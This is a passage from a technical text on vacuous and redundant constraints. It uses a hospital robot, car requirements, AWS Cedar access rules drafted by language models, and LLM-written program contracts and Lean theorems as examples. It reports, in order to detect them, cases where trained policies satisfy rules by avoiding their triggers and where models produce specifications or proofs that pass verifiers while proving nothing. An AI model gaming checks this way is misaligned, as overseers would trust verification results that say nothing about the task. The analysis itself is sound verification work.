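Verification would reveal this only after someone had trained a policy, and the counterexample would look like an error in that policy. Verification might also miss it entirely, because C4, C5 and C12 all pass if the world model contains no fire alarms.

Feng and colleagues call this defect a *vacuous conflict*. A rule has one if its trigger occurs in no trace that satisfies the whole rule set. Their tool looks for it by adding "the trigger occurs at some point" to the rules and having the solver search for a trace. In one of their examples, the dressing robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request unless the patient is underdressed. A second rule requires the curtains to stay closed for 40 minutes after any request. The first rule can never be triggered without a violation, but the second can, because an underdressed patient may also ask for the curtains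 to be opened.

A trigger that can occur in some compliant trace may still make a violation unavoidable in other situations. Suppose the robot must open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling for support, and must keep them closed for 30 minutes after a request from a patient who is not underdressed. If the request comes five minutes after the call, the robot can wait until the ban expires and still meet the deadline. If it comes ten minutes after the call and the curtains are still closed, the ban covers all the remaining time. Feng and colleagues call this a *situational conflict*, and a vacuous conflict is the extreme case in which every triggering situation leads to a violation. In the nine rule sets without vacuous conflicts, they found 20 situational ones, all of which a hospital would miss if it checked only whether each trigger can occur.

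### Is a vacuous constraint always redundant?

Henkel and colleagues, whose tool found the redundancies in the car requirements, state that a vacuous requirement is always redundant. If they are right, a redundancy check would catch every trigger that never occurs, and the hospital could skip the extra queries.

C12 tests the claim. Three constraints have the alarm as their trigger, and that trigger is now dead for all three.

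| Constraint | Do the other eight constraints rule out alarms by themselves? | Redundant? |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (stop command) | yes, C5 and C12 do | yes |
| C5 (still within three steps) | yes, C3, C4 and C12 do | yes |
| C12 (keep moving) | no | no |

Without C12, alarms can occur and the robot must stop for them, which violates C12. So the other constraints do not entail C12, even though its trigger never occurs in a trace that satisfies every constraint, including C12. A vacuous constraint is therefore guaranteed to be redundant only if "vacuous" means that the other constraints alone prevent its trigger, because it then holds whenever they do.

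The published definitions do count it. Feng and colleagues look at traces that satisfy the whole set, including the rule under test. In their curtain example, neither rule entails the other, so the 30-minute rule has a vacuous conflict without being redundant. *Vacuous Real-time Requirements* (Post, Hoenicke and Podelski, 2011) calls a requirement vacuous if the other requirements make it equivalent to a simpler one, for instance to "the trigger never occurs". Given the other eight constraints, C12 is equivalent to "the alarm never sounds", so it is vacuous by this definition too.

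Post and colleagues also write that vacuous requirements are not in conflict. That is true of both their worked examples, where one requirement blocks the trigger of another, but not of C12, which is vacuous because it conflicts with C3 and C4.

In the framework of Fisman and colleagues, two kinds of change can leave a specification's meaning intact: removing a redundant constraint, which weakens part of the specification, and replacing a constraint whose trigger never occurs with a stronger one. They prove that a specification can allow either change without allowing the other.

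So a redundancy check misses C12, the constraint that causes the problem, and flags two that don't cause it. If the hospital runs the deletion algorithm in the order C1 to C8 and then C12, the algorithm deletes C4, because C5 and C12 together exclude alarms. It then keeps C5, because removing C5 as well would allow a trace with an alarm, no stop command and a robot that keeps moving. The final list is {C3, C5, C6, C8, C12}.

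A month later the evacuation officer sees the problem and withdraws C12. Alarms are possible again, but the fire officer's C4 is no longer on the list. A robot that hears the alarm without receiving a stop command and comes to rest three steps later satisfies every remaining constraint, although C3 and C4 would have required it to stop within two. A record that C4 follows from C5 and C12 would have prompted a new query when C12 was withdrawn. It is simpler to check whether each trigger can occur right after the consistency check and before looking for redundancy, because a contradictory list makes every constraint look redundant, and a trigger that can never occur does the same to some of the constraints that share it.

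### How triggers die in practice

Post and colleagues checked 258 requirements from ten software components of Bosch car projects, with 10 to 81 requirements per component. Their method turns each requirement into a pattern that must never be completed. For example, "if the button is held for more than 5 seconds, the assist function does not stay off for more than 10 seconds" forbids a press of more than 5 seconds followed by more than 10 seconds with the function off. An automaton for each requirement tracks how much of its pattern has happened. The tool runs all the automata together and checks whether each can reach the last stage before a violation. If another requirement rules out holding the button for more than 3 seconds, the first automaton never gets past the long press, and the tool reports its requirement as vacuous.

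Eight components had no vacuous requirement. The tool ran out of memory on one of the smallest components, which had only 10 requirements, because the combined automaton had 340,326 transitions. The largest component, with 81 requirements, produced only 35 transitions and had the study's only fault.

Requirement 71 never applied because of an ambiguous phrase in requirement 3. Requirement 71 says that if the accelerator pedal is at 0 and the driver brakes, regeneration must start in less than 1 millisecond. Requirement 3 says that the pedal's range is "between 0 and 100". Someone had formalised this as strictly greater than 0 and strictly less than 100, which made a released pedal impossible. A thorough manual review of the requirements and an engineer's review of the formulas both missed the fault, probably because more than 60 other requirements separated requirements 3 and 71. Finding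 and repairing the fault took about 30 minutes.

One fault in ten components is too little data to estimate a rate, and these lists had already passed review. But the case shows that a trigger may be dead because of a statement that hardly looks like a constraint. Requirement 3 describes a pedal, which the software does not control. In the hospital, a sentence like "the distance sensor reads between 0 and 10 m" could disable every constraint about contact with a person if somebody reads "between" as excluding 0.

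In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016) studied what people write before any review. Twenty people from Arizona State University, with little or no experience with requirements, and ten from industry, with some experience, were given ten English sentences about a car's speed and engine. They drew these requirements in a graphical tool, which produced the formulas. The debugging program then ran three checks in sequence.

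| Check | Formulas checked | Formulas that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Can the formula be both true and false? | 87 | 5 |
| Does every part joined by "and" add something? | 82 | 9 |
| Does every basic fact matter? | 73 | 5 |

The program flagged 19 of the 87 formulas (22%), stopping at the first problem it found in each. The 22% is not the rate at which people make mistakes, because thirty people with ten tasks each could have written 300 formulas, and the program can find only faults of logic. For example, a formula with 80 where the English has 100 passes all three checks. Most checks took seconds or minutes, but the last of the three took about 5 hours on one formula and 11 on another.

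In one error that directly concerns triggers, the English requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds, the speed goes over 100 and stays above 100 for 20 seconds. Several people presumably meant to write "goes over 100 *and then* stays there", but the formula required only that at some time in the first 30 seconds, *if* the speed is over 100, it stays there for 20 seconds. Every possible drive satisfies this. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment, so the formula is true. If the speed is above 100 throughout, it stays there for 20 seconds from the start. Someone with a background in formal logic wrote the same formula in an online survey, so the graphical tool is not the only cause of the error.

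Even specialists can easily make this mistake. In a later experiment, Dokhanchi and colleagues test a car's automatic transmission against the requirement that within 10 seconds the speed exceeds 80, and from then on the engine stays below 4,500 revolutions. Their printed formula again has "if" in place of "and", so any drive in which the car is slower than 80 at some moment in the first 10 seconds satisfies it, including every drive that starts from rest.

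"Whenever A, then B" combines an "if" with *always*. An "if" combined with *eventually* is nearly always a mistake, because one moment without the trigger is enough to make the constraint true. An engineer can search for this combination without a solver.

### Events that the world model rules out

If the constraints allow the trigger to occur, the engineer checks whether the environment does too. She replaces the policy with one that can take any action at any step, and has the model checker search for a trace that contains the trigger. If there is none, the constraint will pass for every policy the hospital could install.

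The simplest cause is that the model omits the triggering event, such as a lift call. Dokhanchi and colleagues warn that a modelling error that prevents a request from ever happening can hide real problems in the system.

Wrong assumptions are harder to spot than missing events. Suppose the world model contains calls, but its builder assumed that the lift accepts a call only while it is empty. Then a wheelchair user can never call the lift while the robot is in it. A check that looked separately for calls and for the robot being in the lift would find both and miss the problem. The Intel engineer who accidentally ruled out a transition by combining two state codes made this kind of mistake.

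The assumption about the lift may also be correct, since some lifts might ignore the call button while they are occupied. In that case, changing the world model cannot repair C6, because its wording is wrong. Wheelchair users who press the button are waiting even though the lift has not registered their call, so the constraint should be triggered when they press the button, not when the lift accepts the call. The engineer needs somebody who knows the lift to say whether the assumption is correct.

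A world model that allows impossible situations is safe to use for proofs, but it can show a trigger occurring when it never could in reality. For example, if the model allows the fire alarm to sound in the basement, but the basement has no alarm, the model checker will return a trace with a basement alarm and the engineer will wrongly conclude that the constraint can be triggered. Someone should therefore check that the trace could really happen.

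The first two answers can both be "yes" even if the trigger never occurs. Suppose somebody is always in the waiting room, and a constraint requires the robot to sound its horn whenever it drives through that room at more than 1 m/s. The constraints alone allow the trigger, because they don't include the fact that the room is always occupied. The world model alone also allows it, because a robot that ignored C1 could drive that fast. But a robot that obeys C1 never drives that fast in an occupied room. The engineer can catch such cases with one more query, which checks the trigger against the constraints and the world model together.

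### Triggers that a robot can avoid

When neither the constraints nor the world model rules out the trigger, the policy is the reason it never occurs. A policy can avoid only some triggers. For example, a robot decides whether to enter the lift, but it has no influence on fire alarms or stop commands.

The engineer can work out in advance which triggers are avoidable. Fisman and colleagues define a version of inherent vacuity in which the stricter specification only has to be realizable, not equivalent to the original. They prove that a specification is vacuous in this sense exactly when *some* system satisfies it vacuously. For each constraint, the engineer replaces the response with *false* and checks whether a robot could guarantee the resulting specification. If it could, the trigger is avoidable.

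| Constraint | With the response replaced by *false* | Can a robot guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|
| C1, C2 | nobody is ever within 2 m | no, people walk up to it |
| C3 | no stop command is ever active | no |
| C4, C5 | the fire alarm never sounds | no |
| C6 | the robot is never in the lift during a call | yes, by staying out |
| C8 | the robot never exceeds 0.5 m/s | yes, by driving slowly |

C7 has no trigger, so the hospital knows before any training that C6 and C8 are the ones that should be re-examined when they pass. The running time of the general form of this check can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification, but a person can fill in the last column for constraints as simple as these.

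The table also shows that whether a robot avoids a trigger depends partly on how the constraint is worded. C1 and C8 are equivalent, yet a robot that never exceeds 0.4 m/s avoids only C8's trigger. In the shorter form of C6, "whenever a wheelchair user calls the lift, the robot is outside it within 5 steps", the trigger occurs every day, but the robot that never uses the lift still satisfies the constraint trivially. Moving a condition from the trigger into the response therefore doesn't prevent trivial satisfaction.

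### Why policies end up avoiding them

Engineers can have a program compute a controller directly from the constraints, which is called *synthesis*. The constraints are then the program's only information about what people want. Given the hospital's original eight constraints, with C4 handled by the wiring, the program could return a controller that never moves the robot. A parked robot keeps every speed limit, obeys every stop command and never blocks the lift, and none of the constraints requires that anyone receive medicine.

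Fisman and colleagues observe that in synthesis one would always prefer the simplified version of an inherently vacuous specification, because the synthesis program then produces a smaller system in less time. This is sensible when the two versions are equivalent. When they are not, preferring small systems is dangerous, because a system that ignores the lift can be smaller than one that uses it politely. At the time, the only usual check on such specifications was whether any system could realize them, and a specification that a parked robot satisfies passes that check.

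Training can also lead to this result. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Suppose a delivery by lift earns 10 points and a slower one by the service ramp earns 8. A wheelchair user calls during 5% of the lift rides, and failing to leave the lift in time carries a 100-point penalty.

Early in training, the robot fails to leave in half of these cases. A delivery by lift is then worth 10 − 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 7.5 points on average, less than the ramp. If the robot left in nine cases out of ten, the lift would be worth 9.5 points, more than the ramp. But once the robot switches to the ramp, it gets no more practice at leaving lifts. Whether it discovers that the lift can be better depends on how often training makes it try actions that currently look worse.

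A larger penalty makes avoidance more likely. At 1,000 points per failure, even the robot that leaves in nine cases out of ten would average only 5 points by lift, and the lift would beat the ramp only if the robot failed in fewer than 4% of cases. An engineer who raises the penalty to protect wheelchair users may therefore get a policy that never learned to make way for them.

The numbers are invented, but the mechanism requires only that the robot has a way to avoid the trigger and that, for some period, it is still bad at the response. If training simply rewards each trace that satisfies the constraint, a trace without the trigger gets the full reward from the start.

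### Does staying out of the lift serve wheelchair users?

A robot that is never in the lift arguably gives the users what they wanted, which was a lift that is free when they need it. It can't delay them at all, whereas C6 would let it delay them by 5 steps. Avoiding the lift also doesn't depend on the robot noticing the call, finding its way out or having room to leave. Safety engineers generally prefer to remove a hazard if they can, and by that standard the hospital has done better than the users asked.

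The case against is that the robot may pass C6 by withholding a service from the people C6 was meant to protect. If it has no other way to the upper floors, patients there go without medicine, and some of them may use wheelchairs. The problem is clearer with a different constraint, "whenever the robot hands medicine to a wheelchair user, it lowers its tray", which a robot satisfies if it never serves wheelchair users.

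The second objection is that circumstances may change. The ramp may close for repairs, or a nurse may push the robot into the lift to get it out of the way. The policy may never have met this situation in training, and the verdict on C6 gives no reason to expect that the robot will leave the lift.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the constraint's author wants the trigger to happen. Nobody wants robots to speed past people, so the union hoped the robot would avoid C8's trigger. Wheelchair users do want their medicine, so avoiding the tray constraint's trigger harms them. The lift constraint is an intermediate case, because a ride has no value to wheelchair users in itself but deliveries by lift may. Staying out of the lift serves them if the robot delivers everything on time by the ramp, but evades their constraint if deliveries fail.

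### Requiring a witness

The hospital can reject a pass on C6 unless the policy has at least one trace in which the robot is in the lift when a wheelchair user calls. The vacuity check on C6's response already looks for such a trace.

A witness requirement can't be written as another constraint, because a constraint must hold on every trace and the required behaviour only has to occur on one. Feng and colleagues let rule writers state a desirable behaviour as a fact, and their tool then checks whether the rules allow it. In their example, a robot should call support within 10 minutes when a patient falls, and leave the patient within 15 minutes of calling. It should also be able to stay with a fallen patient for at least 30 minutes. The rules are too restrictive because they make it leave within 25 minutes of the fall. In the study, the tool found two such problems, both in a system that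 monitors drivers' attention.

This check works on the rules alone, before a policy exists. For the finished policy, requiring a single witness is a weak test. A robot that takes the lift one night a year would pass, as would one that enters only when the corridor is empty and once meets someone unexpectedly. The hospital could require witnesses in several situations that the users choose, such as a call on each floor, but it can't list every situation.

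### Requiring the service

A stronger remedy is a constraint that forces the robot to deal with the situation, such as "whenever a delivery for an upper floor is waiting, the robot enters the lift within ten minutes". However, the robot can satisfy this constraint by rolling into the lift and straight out again. The constraint also forbids the ramp, which may be the better route for everyone.

The constraint "Whenever a delivery for an upper floor is waiting, the medicine arrives within an hour" avoids both problems. Its trigger is a nurse's order, which the robot can't prevent, and its response is the result people care about. C6 may still pass vacuously if the robot can meet the deadline by the ramp, but then the users lose nothing. If the robot has to take the lift to meet the deadline, C6 no longer passes vacuously.

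The new constraint can conflict with the old ones. If there is no ramp and wheelchair users call the lift so often that the robot never completes a ride, no policy can satisfy both C6 and the deadline. Before training starts, the engineer should therefore repeat the trigger queries and check that a robot could follow the new list of constraints in the world model. If it can't, the parties have to decide who waits.

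### Testing where the constraint applies

Simulation wastes effort on traces without the trigger, while an exact verifier does not, because every violation contains the trigger. Dokhanchi and colleagues tested the simulated automatic transmission with a program that varies the driver's inputs to search for violations. For each requirement, they counted the runs in which the trigger never occurred.

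| Requirement on the transmission | Runs without the trigger |
|---|---|
| After a shift from gear two to gear one, no return to gear two within 2.5 seconds | 1,989 of 2,000 |
| After a shift into gear one, no other gear for 2.5 seconds | 1,994 of 2,000 |
| If the engine stays at or below 4,500 revolutions throughout, speed stays at or below 85 for the first 10 seconds | 97 of 307 |

Only 11 runs tested the first requirement, because only those included the relevant gear shift. If all the runs had been independent and none had shown a violation, the engineer could claim with 95% confidence that the requirement holds on at least 99.85% of runs. Among runs with the gear shift, she could claim with the same confidence only that it holds on at least 76%, because 0.76^11 is about 0.05. For C6, a wheelchair user would want the second kind of figure, since days when nobody calls don't matter to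 her.

Raising it to 99% takes 299 runs in which the trigger occurs and there is no violation. If the trigger occurs in 11 of every 2,000 runs, that means about 54,000 simulations. It takes less computation to first find inputs that make the gear shift or the lift call happen, and then search for violations only among those runs. Dokhanchi and colleagues recommend using their counts this way, to find starting conditions under which the trigger occurs.

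The trigger also has to occur while the constraint applies. If a constraint covers only calls in the first 30 minutes of a shift, a call 45 minutes in doesn't test it. Dokhanchi and colleagues' program computes this window for each trigger by adding up the time limits of the operators around it. If an outer operator covers 1 to 2 seconds from the start, and an operator inside it covers 4 to 6 seconds after that, the inner trigger counts only between seconds 5 and 8.

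None of this helps with a policy that avoids the trigger completely, because there are no runs with the trigger to select. The engineer can instead start the simulation or the verifier with the robot already in the lift and a wheelchair user calling, and see whether the robot leaves. A failure in this test may never occur in practice, and the hospital could reasonably ignore it if only the policy can bring the robot into the lift. If a nurse could push the robot in, that event belongs in the world model. The trigger of C6 can then occur even if the policy avoids the lift, and the ordinary verification run checks whether the robot leaves for a wheelchair user.

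## Redundant and vacuous rules written by language models for AI agents

So far, an engineer has translated each of the hospital's demands into a formula by hand. A language model can now translate a demand written in plain English into a formal rule. Adding a rule then takes so little effort that lists of rules grow quickly.

Longer rule lists contain more defects. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a lawyer and a doctor worked systematically through everything that Casper, a robot for people with dementia, can do. They wrote 57 rules, too many to check by hand. A solver found that 12 were redundant and 22 had triggers that cannot occur without breaking some rule. The 19 rules that a philosopher and a psychologist wrote for a smartphone app had neither defect. The rule writers and the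 systems differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. Some of the 12 redundancies may also be side effects of the 22 rules with such triggers, just as C12 made C4 look redundant in the hospital example.

People wrote those rules, but using a language model to write rules adds other difficulties. If the model translates each party's sentence separately, it may call the same fact *near* in the patients' rule and *person_close* in the staff union's. A solver treats these as unrelated facts and does not detect that C1 and C8 are equivalent. A model can also write a condition that is grammatically correct and mentions only real facts, yet can never be true.

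### Amazon's checks on access rules

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a program that issues refunds. An access rule permits or forbids such calls. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a service for managing these rules, which it calls "policies". The service left its trial phase on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway outside the agent checks every tool call and blocks it unless an access rule permits it.

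An administrator can write access rules in English. In a blog post from May 2026, AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, two of the company's scientists describe what happens next:

1. A language model translates the English into Cedar, an open-source language for access rules.
2. A program compares the draft with a schema, a list of the tools and parameters that exist at the gateway. This catches a rule about a tool that doesn't exist.
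3. A program called Cedar Analysis turns the rule into a formula, and a solver looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions.
4. The findings guide corrections to the draft.

The schema also reduces the naming problem, because two rules about the size of a refund have to use the same parameter.

The post illustrates the third step with a rule that permits a refund when the customer's tier is Gold and the customer's tier is Platinum, unless the refund exceeds $1,000. The solver looks for a request that matches the rule:

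tier = Gold ∧ tier = Platinum ∧ refund ≤ 1000

The solver returns "unsatisfiable" because a customer has only one tier, so the rule can never permit a refund. The author meant "or", which would let a Gold customer's request for $80 satisfy the formula. The schema check cannot find this mistake because the tool, the tier and the refund amount all exist.

In this example the mistake makes the gateway too strict, because the gateway blocks anything that no rule permits. The same mistake in a forbid rule would make it too lax. For example, if each account has only one status, a rule that forbids refunds to accounts that are both suspended and closed never blocks a refund.

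The post also gives an example of a rule that always applies. The rule permits a bulk discount if the order quantity is at least 100, the order quantity is less than 100, or the customer has Platinum status. Every order meets one of the first two conditions.

When an administrator attaches access rules to a gateway, Cedar Analysis checks the entire set for conflicting or redundant rules. According to the post, the operation fails if it finds such errors, and the administrator receives a description of the problem. This is the default, but AWS's *CreatePolicy* explains that an administrator can choose a setting that accepts a rule despite the findings. According to *CreatePolicy*, the analysis still runs under this setting, but according to AWS's *Policy create and update*, only the schema check does.

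AWS claims that feeding the solver's findings back to the language model significantly improves the accuracy of the rules, but it gives no figures.

Cedar evaluates each call independently of earlier ones, so the solver only has to consider one call at a time. The service now also supports Dogwood, a language for rules that depend on a session's history. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives examples such as requiring an approval before a transfer or keeping a running total under a budget. Checking these rules for redundancy can be much harder because they constrain traces rather than single calls.

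### What redundancy means for permits and forbids

The hospital's constraints all have to hold at once, so a strict constraint makes a looser one redundant. Permits work the other way round. A call needs only one matching permit, so a *broad* permit makes a narrower one redundant. Forbids override permits. If P₁ to Pₙ are the sets of calls that the permits match, and F₁ to Fₘ the sets that the forbids match, the gateway allows

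(P₁ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ) \ (F₁ ∪ … ∪ Fₘ),

which means every call that matches at least one permit and no forbid.

Suppose the hospital also has an agent that orders medicines for its staff, with these access rules:

| | Type | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | permit | Nurses order up to 20 packs of any medicine. |
| P2 | permit | Nurses on night duty order up to 10 packs of any medicine. |
| P3 | permit | Trainee pharmacists order up to 5 packs of opioids. |
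| P4 | permit | Nurses order up to 30 packs of antibiotics. |
| F1 | forbid | Anyone except a senior pharmacist orders opioids. |
| F2 | forbid | Anyone orders more than 20 packs. |

To test a permit, an engineer asks the solver for a call that matches that permit but no other permit and no forbid. If there is none, deleting the permit changes no decision. No such call exists for P2, P3 or P4, but the reasons differ.

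P2 is redundant because P1 already covers every order it permits. Night nurses get what P2's author wanted for them.

P3 has no effect because F1 blocks every order that P3 permits. Trainee pharmacists may believe they can order opioids, but the gateway refuses each time. AWS's post has a similar pair, in which one rule permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers and another forbids refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers.

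P4 combines the two cases. P1 covers its orders of up to 20 packs, and F2 blocks the rest. A program that compared P4 with only one other rule at a time would miss that P4 is redundant.

A forbid changes a decision only if it matches a call that a permit also matches and no other forbid matches. F2 does this while P4 is on the list, because without F2, P4 would allow orders of 21 to 30 packs of antibiotics. Once the hospital deletes P4, no permit allows more than 20 packs, so F2 changes nothing.

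The hospital should still keep F2. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* recommends forbidding something that the gateway already blocks by default because somebody may later write a broader permit. If the head nurse adds a permit for 50 packs of bandages next year, F2 will keep the limit at 20 until the person responsible for F2 agrees to an exception. The language model may write such forbids without being told to. When the IT company Classmethod tried the trial version, as described in Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a request to make orders viewable but not editable produced a permit for viewing and a forbid for creating and updating.

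Permits without effect are more dangerous to keep than forbids without effect, which can only block calls. If the hospital keeps P3 and someone withdraws F1, trainees can order opioids at once, although nobody has decided that they should.

Cedar Analysis can also compare two versions of a set of rules. In AWS's example, one rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited editions. An administrator then narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The new rule allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule refused, even though the new text is longer and looks stricter. Cedar Analysis reports that the new version is more permissive.

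### Common knowledge as a source of background facts

A schema fixes the names of the tools' parameters, but it does not specify how the things they name are related. In an example from Feng and colleagues, one rule requires a robot to mute its notifications when the battery is low, and another requires it to send the user a warning under the same condition. A reader sees the conflict, but the solver treats muting and warning as unrelated events that can happen together.

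The researchers gave GPT-4 the list of events and measurements in a rule set and had it propose the missing facts as relations, such as "these two events cannot happen at the same time" or "this event is a kind of that one", with a justification for each. A program then removed relations that contradicted one another. The people who wrote the rules accepted or rejected the rest, and the solver used the accepted relations as background facts.

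They tried this on the same nine systems and 233 human-written rules as the N-Check study, which had found eight redundant rules and no vacuous conflicts. GPT-4 proposed 103 relations, and a majority of the reviewers accepted 53. With these, the solver found seven more redundant rules and six vacuous conflicts, all of which the reviewers considered relevant. The N-Check study had missed the vacuous conflicts because nobody had written down the facts needed to detect them. Five of the six were in the system that directs patients through an emergency department, where the reviewers had accepted 15 relations.

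The reviewers rejected 50 relations. Their review is needed because a solver that treats a false statement as a background fact may report a necessary rule as redundant, and the hospital may then stop verifying that rule. For the car that makes way for emergency vehicles, 19 of GPT-4's 25 proposals were wrong. Reviewing took 4 to 30 minutes per system. As in the N-Check study, the reviewers were co-authors, though they worked separately from the developers.

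GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones would probably make fewer false proposals. Kolyakov and colleagues do not list the language-model step among the components of the group's 2025 tool, and people still have to repair the rules themselves.

### Asking the model whether its own rules are vacuous

In hardware design, language models write the properties that a model checker then verifies. In *LASA*, Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write security properties from the documentation of eight circuit designs. The model produced 450 properties, and the researchers counted 377 as correct. Of these, 357 passed a vacuity check, so about 5% of the correct properties were vacuous.

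That percentage is weak evidence because it depends on the language model's opinion. The researchers prompted the model with nine theorems about vacuity and asked it to judge each property by them, and it rejected 20. Some of the theorems can't be used to tell a vacuous property from any other. One, for example, states that a certain decision problem is coNP-complete.

One rejected property requires a counter above 1 to decrease by one at the next clock tick. The researchers call it potentially vacuous because the counter might be stuck at 0 or 1. A model checker could determine whether it is by searching for a trace in which the counter exceeds 1, and the project already used a commercial model checker to verify the properties.

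LASA also discards the properties it classifies as vacuous, whereas the engineers at IBM and Intel investigated them. If the counter is supposed to exceed 1 and never does, the circuit has a fault that the discarded property could have revealed.

### How often model-written specifications are empty

Researchers have collected better data on specifications for computer programs. A specification, or *contract*, has a *precondition*, which describes the permitted inputs, and a *postcondition*, which describes what the output must satisfy. These correspond to a constraint's trigger and response. If the precondition is never true, or the postcondition is always true, every program satisfies the contract.

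In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five language models write contracts, programs and proofs for 762 tasks, using four workflows. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, accepted 7,081 of the 13,659 results that contained the requested function. For each accepted contract, the researchers then used Verus to try to prove that the precondition is always false or the postcondition always true.

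It succeeded for 104 contracts, or 1.5%. For at least 17 of these, the task's reference contract was equally empty. Outright vacuity was therefore rare on average, but its rate depended on the workflow. With GPT-4o and a few worked examples in the prompt, 0.4% of the contracts from one workflow had a provably empty postcondition, compared with 12.6% from another. The averages may not apply to the strongest models of 2026, since none of the five models is among them.

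*Re:Form* (2025) supports the same conclusion with an older and smaller sample of 115 failures by a small model that writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Four of the specifications were trivial and 60 were too weak. In most of the remaining cases, the verifier could not complete the proof.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) report a much worse result from rebuilding another group's method with Claude Opus 4.7 and running it ten times on each of 164 short programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. The verifier had proved that these programs terminate and contain no errors such as reading past the end of a list, but it had proved nothing about their results.

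The cause was the prompt rather than the model. The prompt's example had no postcondition and was followed by a few test cases, and the model copied that pattern. Results were similar on two harder sets of tasks, where about nine in ten accepted programs lacked a postcondition. A team that measured success only by the verifier's acceptance rate would have reported 99% success.

### Theorems with contradictory assumptions

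In mathematics, language models translate textbook statements into Lean, a program that checks proofs. A theorem's assumptions correspond to a rule's trigger, and if they contradict each other, any conclusion follows.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a mistranslated problem from a benchmark of competition mathematics. The original problem concerns an infinite sequence of the letters a and b whose smallest period is N. The translation required that the sequence not repeat with any shorter period, but accidentally included a period of 0. Every sequence repeats after a shift of 0, so no sequence satisfied the assumptions. A language model proved the theorem from this contradiction without doing any of the mathematics in the original problem. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the statement.

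Such a contradiction can be hard to see when each assumption looks right. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, two functions used in optics. The project checked the Lean translation by having it translated back into English, and the result was judged faithful. A later review of the proof showed that two assumptions, one about the completeness of the list of zeros and one about their order, could not both be true.

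The project now runs a vacuity check similar to replacing a response with *false*. A program replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the existing proof still works. If it does, the proof never used the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. Like the solver proofs that Simmonds and colleagues analysed, the check can reveal vacuity but not rule it out.

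Some models write statements that are trivially true. *Lean-GAP* (2026) lists patterns of this kind in translations of graduate algebra problems. In one, the conclusion is "True", which occurred 85 times with one model and never with another. In another, the model defines the problem's central concept as "True", so every theorem about it holds even though the theorem looks normal. A text search can find such definitions without a solver.

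### Rules that pass every check and are still wrong

Suppose the pharmacy director writes: "Allow the agent to release medicine when a doctor or a nurse approves and the patient's identity is confirmed." The language model can translate this in two ways:

- (doctor ∨ nurse) ∧ identity
- doctor ∨ (nurse ∧ identity)

Under the second rule, a doctor's approval is enough even if nobody has confirmed who the patient is. Both rules permit some requests and refuse others, neither contains a contradiction, and neither is necessarily redundant, so the solver accepts whichever one the model writes. The trigger also occurs every day. AWS warns customers about sentences of the form "A or B and C" and asks them to add brackets.

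Mistakes like this appear to be much more common than vacuity. Wang and colleagues tested the 7,081 accepted contracts on examples of correct outputs, wrong outputs and invalid inputs, and 23.6% gave the wrong answer on at least one example. Verus proved 46.8% equivalent to the reference contract. A failed proof of equivalence doesn't establish a difference, so the proportion with the wrong meaning is probably between a quarter and a half. The researchers also reviewed 61 suspicious reference contracts and considered 36 of them probably defective.

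One of the faulty contracts was for a function that returns the shortest list in a collection. It required the result to have the right length, but not to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a program could return [9] and pass verification.

Vempaty and colleagues found a similar problem in their own system, which accepts a program only if its postcondition refers to a separately written specification. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the accepted programs still failed hidden tests. If the tests and tools are correct, those programs had been proved to meet a specification that did not describe the task.

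Newer models make such mistakes too. In an example from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), two numbers in a pair must have no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition that only requires them not to both be even, so 3 and 6 pass.

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports that an automated check classified 74% of the proved Lean statements as non-trivial and correct, but a manual audit found that only about 43% matched the original mathematics problem. The models that translated the problems into Lean had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

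Asking a model to review its own translation does not reliably catch errors. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project on the theory of machine learning, the AI missed three wrong statements in several rounds of self-review, and a human found them by constructing counterexamples.

Examples can be collected before anyone writes a rule, and they test its meaning directly. The pharmacy director could list ten requests that the agent must grant and ten that it must refuse, including one in which a doctor approves but the patient's identity is unknown. Wang and colleagues tested such examples on 943 altered versions of 395 contracts that Verus had proved equivalent to their references. The examples exposed 81.8% of the changes. They caught 334 of 415 weakened postconditions but none of the 72 stricter ones, because the program being tested still met them. Of the contracts that passed every example, Verus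 could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference.

An engineer could have the model translate the director's sentence several times and use the solver to find a request on which two translations disagree. For the two versions above, the solver would return a doctor's approval without a confirmed identity, and the director could say, without reading any Cedar, whether that request should be allowed. But if every translation contains the same misreading, the solver finds no disagreement, and only an example the director thought of herself can expose the mistake.
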